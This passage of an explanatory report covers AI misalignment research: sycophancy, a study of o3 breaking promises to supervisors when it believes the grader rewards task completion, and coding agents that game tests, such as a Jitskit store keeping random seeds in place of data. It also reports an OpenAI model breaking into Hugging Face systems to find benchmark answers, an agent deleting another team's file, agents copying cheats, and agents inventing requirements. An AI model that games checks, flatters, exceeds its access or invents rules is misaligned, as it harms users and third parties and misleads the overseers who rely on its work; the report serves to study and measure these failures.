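| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
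| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. It succeeded by the company's measure, but users barely preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of the same platform published in August 2026, suggests this is partly because some users, especially Democrats, reply to posts to object to them, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows those users more such posts. The study did not test this explanation causally.

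Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they wanted therefore corrected one fault of ranking by engagement, but it favoured tweets they agreed with. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is also a stated preference, and it seems to have a similar weakness.

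The study is limited because it captured one moment, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and a new ranking had only twenty tweets to choose from. Better signals need not hurt a platform's business. In the journal version, Milli and colleagues (2025) cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can keep more users coming back.

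### A flawed objective or a wrongly learned goal

Training can fail because the objective is flawed, so that bad behaviour earns a high score. It can also fail when the objective is sound but the model learns something else that happened to score equally well during training.

In one game experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right, which worked as long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. Similarly, a model trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both are cases of underspecification. The faults came from training data that did not distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one, not from the reward or the labels.

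Engineers can tell the two apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original objective. In the game, running past a coin earns nothing, so the agent had learned the wrong goal. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's flattering replies earned more reward than before, so the objective was at fault. The remedies also differ. Moving the coin around during training would help the agent, but training GPT-4o on more conversations with the same reward would only have taught it more flattery.

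### Models that side with their grader

A model might also learn the goal of scoring well with whatever process grades it. This would be hard to detect, because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure this by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes to match.

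They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learns the reverse. The researchers set the grader against the leaders because a model that heard only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. If p₁ is how often the first copy puts the task before honesty, and p₂ how often the second does, the measure is

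gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but needs the tool to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task done | Broke it if the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
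|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The team also ran 14 coding tests using harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the gap grew during training when the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, but changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. That counts against the idea that later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. On one style choice, an open model that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

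The percentages come from a single training run in which OpenAI left out safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests on the model trained to please users.

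Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training, the usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal, may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward also scores well on the new cases. Such a model could also pass a test for sycophancy if it recognised the test. OpenAI's accounts don't suggest that GPT-4o did this, and the fact that flattery earned reward is enough to explain why the model learned it.

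### Stating the purpose in words

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution, long documents that describe how their models should behave and that the companies also use in training. These documents come closer to stating a purpose than any reward signal does. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

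Such a document can also contradict itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, then compared the replies of twelve models. The models disagreed strongly on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then had three language models judge whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five replies were judged non-compliant or doubtful for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

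Some of these failures exposed conflicts in the document. It has one rule that models should assume good intentions and another that they should avoid helping with dangerous activities. When a request could come from a researcher or an attacker, helping can break the second rule and refusing can break the first. No system can satisfy a contradictory specification S, so the relation D, S ⊨ R holds only vacuously.

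Other cases were open to interpretation. A parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge accepted the reply because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it for leaving out established science. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of replies. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of overall agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements show where the document's writers need to add an example or a clearer order of priority. The figures do not measure how often the document fails in ordinary use, because judges can also make mistakes and the researchers chose difficult requests.

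In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) measure obedience instead of consistency. They extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents, including both companies' documents and several regulations, and wrote four test prompts for each usable rule. About 68% of the rules in the companies' documents could be followed or broken in a single reply, compared with 25% in regulations on business conduct. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of theirs in Anthropic's document. The main judge was also a Claude model. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in the same order, but a model's overall compliance score differed by up to 22 points between judges, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

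Written values can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to turn values such as supportiveness into scoring rules. Its rules for "social harmony" included rewarding replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small model on each, and on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained on the values and 36.9% in those trained on the opposites, a small difference that appeared for all 20 values.

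### Sycophancy in late 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 recent models from several companies 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The share of messages that drew such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse, at least when the profile is prominent. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so the rates do not describe everyday conversations.

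In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. They described 30 decisions to each model, such as how to invest money, first with the user leaning one way and then the other. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. This measure of sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, although models have become much more capable.

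The effect on decisions was milder than most experts had predicted. In an experiment with 1,500 people, talking to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also gave them useful information. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, that benefit almost disappeared.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, whereas the people who tried OpenAI's update before release seemed to like it. This may be because Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to agree more, while OpenAI's training had selected the kinds of agreement that earned a thumbs-up.

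## Coding agents judged by tests: when the success criterion is met and the purpose is not

In 2026, a coding agent made a database about six times faster by not storing the data, and the database still passed every correctness test. Pass-or-fail tests should make code easier to judge than the conversations behind ChatGPT's flattery, but here the agent met the success criterion without serving the database's purpose.

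A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and revise its work based on the results. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a set of agents that write a key-value store from scratch for one particular use. A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. Engineers usually take years to build one and design it for many customers, so it includes features that any given customer never uses. A Jitskit run costs a median of $63, and the resulting stores beat the best existing one on all 18 specifications the team tried, by up to 4.6 times, which made a good case for using agents.

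In each round, the agents propose a design, write it and receive the results of two checks. One checks that every read returns the last value written, and the other measures speed on the YCSB benchmark. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. YCSB calculates each value from its key and a small seed, so the agents' program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a client asked for it.

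An example specification in the same paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory limit of 8 GB. The seeds would take up only 4 GB, so a program that stored them instead of the values could keep everything in fast memory. But a customer's real data does not come from a seed, so such a store would lose it.

### Three gaps between a passing test and a useful program

Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Jitskit, use this case to explain how an agent can pass every check and still fail. They distinguish six things.

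| Symbol | Meaning | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the responsible people want | A fast store that keeps whatever clients put in it |
| R | The stated requirements | Reads return the last value written; high speed |
| W | The real world | Clients save arbitrary values |
| M | The assumed environment | The benchmark's keys and predictable values |
| P | The implementation | The program that stores seeds |
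| E | The evaluator | The correctness tests and the speed measurement |

The agent revises P until

E(P, R, M) = pass

The requirement gap is between I and R, and the environment gap is between M and W. M corresponds to Jackson's domain assumptions. The evaluation gap exists when a program passes E but violates R under conditions that M allows, usually because the tests do not cover every case.

A formal proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every run that M allows. But it would not have exposed the seed trick. If M contains only the benchmark's values, the program does return the last value written, and a proof would have confirmed this. The proofs about the aircraft networks had the same limit.

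Krentsel and colleagues blame both outer gaps, because nobody had written that the store must keep arbitrary values, and because the test values were predictable. The environment gap was probably more important. If clients can save anything, a program can return the last value only by keeping it in some form. The original requirement would therefore have been enough with unpredictable test data. The Jitskit team's fix included hidden randomness in the values and also called for tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure, which check behavior that ordinary reads do not.

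Another Jitskit failure came from the requirements alone. A specification set a memory budget of 8 GB. The first working store used 8.0 GB before doing any work, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The human author had assumed that any reasonable engineer would leave some memory free. After the team added a field for free memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free.

### What counts as reward hacking

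Krentsel and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly than people usually do. The evaluator must accept a program that would violate I in use, and the search must have selected that program because the violation improved its score. A bug that the tests happen to miss therefore doesn't count, but it does count if an agent removes the locks that keep simultaneous operations from interfering because this makes the program faster and the test traffic never exposes the danger. The definition requires neither an intent to deceive nor a model that has learned to satisfy its grader, as OpenAI's o3 seemed to have, because a search that keeps the fastest passing program is enough.

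A second hack from Jitskit shows that one cannot tell from the code alone whether a shortcut is legitimate. The team tested a store on recorded traffic from Meta, in which the keys were closely packed integers. The agent left out the hash function, which normally spreads arbitrary keys across the storage slots, and used the key's digits as the slot number. With text keys, or with new keys added later, two keys could share a slot and the store would silently return the wrong data. The team fixed this by scrambling the keys at random in each run. But if a customer's keys will always be closely packed integers, the team should write that into the specification, which would make the same code a legitimate optimisation.

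A coding agent can also cause damage outside the program it is working on. In July 2026, an OpenAI model working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. The task rewarded solutions but did not state that the model had to work them out inside the test environment.

### Whether anyone can certify that the gaps are closed

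Krentsel and colleagues claim that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either outer gap is closed. People cannot put everything they want into words, they change their minds when they see a system working, and they cannot judge every possible run in advance. Reasoning within M, the description of the environment, cannot reveal what M leaves out, and a fuller description would be another M with the same limitation.

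The gap between passing the tests and serving the purpose is smaller for some tasks. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so engineers can check its arithmetic completely, though not its heat or power consumption. In formal mathematics, there is no gap between the test environment and the real one, but someone can still translate a conjecture into the wrong formal statement. An agent that speeds up an existing program can use the old program's behaviour as a reference, which considerably narrows the gap between the stated requirements and the intended ones. Even then, if no test stores a 4 MB value, the tests don't show whether the new program can handle one.

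Outside such cases the claim is hard to dispute, partly because it follows from the definitions. As Krentsel and colleagues define it, intent has no authoritative written form, and any attempt to write it down belongs to R, so no document can prove that R matches I. However, engineers usually need to know only how often a system will do something unacceptable, and they can put an upper limit on this by sampling real use. Suppose a new store handles a million randomly chosen customer requests while the old one checks each answer. If every answer is right, the error rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. The seed trick would have failed this test almost at once. The limit covers only errors that the check can detect, and it holds only while customers keep using the store in the same way.

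Because these gaps remain, Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the agent's work. When a system misbehaves, the team keeps the evidence needed to reproduce the fault and works out whether the program, the requirements, the assumed environment, the evaluator or a safeguard needs to change. The team then makes the change, runs the agent again, and releases the result to a few users first, having decided in advance when to stop the release. For the key-value store, a monitor running in production could also compare what clients read with what they wrote.

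People with authority over the system's purpose have to make the important decisions in this loop. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more AI reviewers is not enough, because those reviewers work from the same incomplete documents. Jitskit does have an AI auditor, which looks for reward hacks every few rounds and adds tests. The team found that without Jitskit, Claude Code, a general coding agent, either produced reward hacks or performed 1.3 to 5.4 times worse. An auditor can apply general knowledge, such as that a database should store data, but it cannot determine whether a particular customer's keys will always be integers.

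### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a problem reported in an open-source project and runs tests on the patch the agent proposes. In the real project, a maintainer would read the patch and decide whether to merge it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

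According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. LeadDev explains that the researchers mixed in human-written patches as a baseline, because maintainers also reject some good human work. For example, if maintainers accepted 36% of an agent's patches and 72% of human patches that the projects had already merged, the agent's adjusted rate would be 36 / 72, or 50%. daily.dev reports that maintainers' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Maintainers rejected patches for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the main problem.

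Poor quality is a gap in the requirements, since the tests didn't check whether the code was readable. The other two reasons involve faults in the code's behavior that the tests missed. Krentsel and colleagues cite a separate audit in which 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

METR does not treat its result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do because, unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. Benchmark scores can also be too low. OpenAI points out that the tests in such benchmarks were written to validate one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that works.

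### Instructions that leave requirements out

A maintainer can reject a bad patch, but someone who asks an agent for a change may not know what to check. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice.

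The researchers first examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them. The annotators also counted evidence that appeared during the session, such as error messages, so the agent could not necessarily have inferred these requirements at the start.

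The researchers then built a benchmark of 40 programming tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a computer can check, and an agent can discover all of them from the project's files, records or experiments. The user's opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. A language model simulates the user. When a submission fails, the simulated user sees one consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and writes a new message about it. For comparison, agents attempted each task with the full specification. The table gives the range across eight leading models.

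| Condition | Tasks with all five requirements met | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification, one submission | 61–83% | 84–94% |
| Partial instruction, first submission | 3–28% | 42–69% |
| Partial instruction, up to four submissions | 23–63% | 53–85% |
| Partial instruction followed literally, first submission | 0–19% | 26–50% |

Each model's success rate on the first submission was 53 to 67 points lower with the partial instruction than with the full specification. Feedback recovered part of this loss. After the first submission, the models fixed 37–59% of the faults the user reported in their next attempt, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone mentioned them. They often fixed only the case the user had complained about and left the underlying rule unmet.

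The researchers had three models explore the project and write a plan before starting work, but this did not improve their results. One model succeeded as often as before, and the other two slightly less often. For those two, the share of requirements met fell by 11 and 14 percentage points, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. They often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

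In a review of 100 failed attempts, the evidence was often already available to the agent. In 21 of them, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but did not correct the violation. In another 25, the agent made up a rule instead of using one that the project documented.

### How much of the loss comes from the design

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the researchers built the tasks. They had an AI system write the tasks and told it to give the user a partial and possibly mistaken view. Every instruction omits at least three of the five requirements, whereas 44% of instructions in the real sessions omitted nothing that mattered. A task also counts as a success only if the model meets all five requirements, which magnifies the loss. If a model meets each requirement independently 69% of the time, it meets all five in only 16% of tasks. The share of requirements met fell by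 23 to 43 percentage points.

The simulated user also makes the tasks harder than much real work. It answers an agent's questions only from the same partial understanding, whereas a real developer might know the answer or look it up. To check the simulation, the researchers regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, and 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the user was supposed to know. This shows that the simulation is consistent, but not that it is realistic. Kaiming Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out common behaviour, such as revealing requirements a few at a time.

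The 53 to 67 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much vague instructions reduce performance in practice. Comparing the second and fourth rows of the table is more useful, because both use the same tasks and opening instructions. The share of requirements met was 16 to 34 points higher when a model was told to treat the instruction as evidence about the goal and to investigate the project than when it followed the instruction literally.

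### How often agents cheat

An agent that misses an unstated requirement may not have noticed it. Cheating is harder to excuse, because the agent passes a check in a way that defeats the check's purpose. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

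| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

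The seven lowest cheating rates belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and newer models tend to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. This suggests that training explains much of the difference, though a stronger model may also cheat less because it can finish more tasks honestly. The tracker measures behaviour, so it cannot separate these explanations. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

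Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion could equally be a failure to infer an unstated requirement, so a low score probably reflects some ability to infer such requirements as well as honesty.

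Cheating is difficult to count when the evidence lies in long logs. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta assembled 169 logs of research agents cheating. In 41 of them the agent had actually cheated, and in the other 128 researchers had inserted cheating commands into normal runs. The logs averaged 264 commands, typically with only one cheat. The best model at finding the cheating commands had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65 out of 100. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor and treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case its tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the problem by building shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

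Cheating rates also depend on what agents see and are told. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled "rejected" still copied it, so a team running many agents should remove cheats from the agents' shared records as well as reject them.

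### Writing more down or inferring more

The first remedy is to specify more. This worked better than anything else in the benchmark of partial instructions, where models that rarely succeeded with a partial instruction completed most tasks with a full one. But writing fuller specifications takes time, and people can include only what they think of. The Jitskit team knew databases well but did not think to require that a store keep the data it is given. Each added test also gives the agent something new to exploit, and a test that describes one solution may rule out better ones. Similarly, prompts that forbid particular cheats may not prevent others, so Efroni tests whether they do.

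The second remedy is for the agent to work out what its user would have wanted. This saves the user effort and can catch the double charge before it affects a customer. But the agent may invent a requirement. Krentsel and colleagues call this hallucination and give the example of an agent that decides on its own to discard duplicate refund requests. Two customers with similar orders might then receive only one refund between them.

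Users already complain about agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports and reward hacking in 6.0%. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice an unwanted change than a subtle cheat, so the figures do not give the true ratio of overeagerness to reward hacking. But they suggest that an agent trained to infer more about what users want could easily annoy them or damage their work.

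Whether an agent should act on an inference depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the inferred requirement is wrong, L the cost of acting on it if so, and A the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

q × L > A

Suppose the chance of a mistake, q, is 10% and asking the user a question costs $10 of their time. If undoing a mistaken edit costs $50, the expected loss is $5 and the agent should go ahead. If a mistake would send out $5,000 in wrong refunds, the expected loss is $500 and the agent should ask. Krentsel and colleagues similarly recommend limiting agents to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer, and requiring approval for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders.

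An agent can also add what it infers to the specification. In the payment example, it could write "each order is charged exactly once" as a requirement, add a test that simulates a lost confirmation, and show both to the owner along with the records that led to them. The owner can then approve or correct one sentence without reading the code, and the next agent to work on the checkout will have the requirement in writing.
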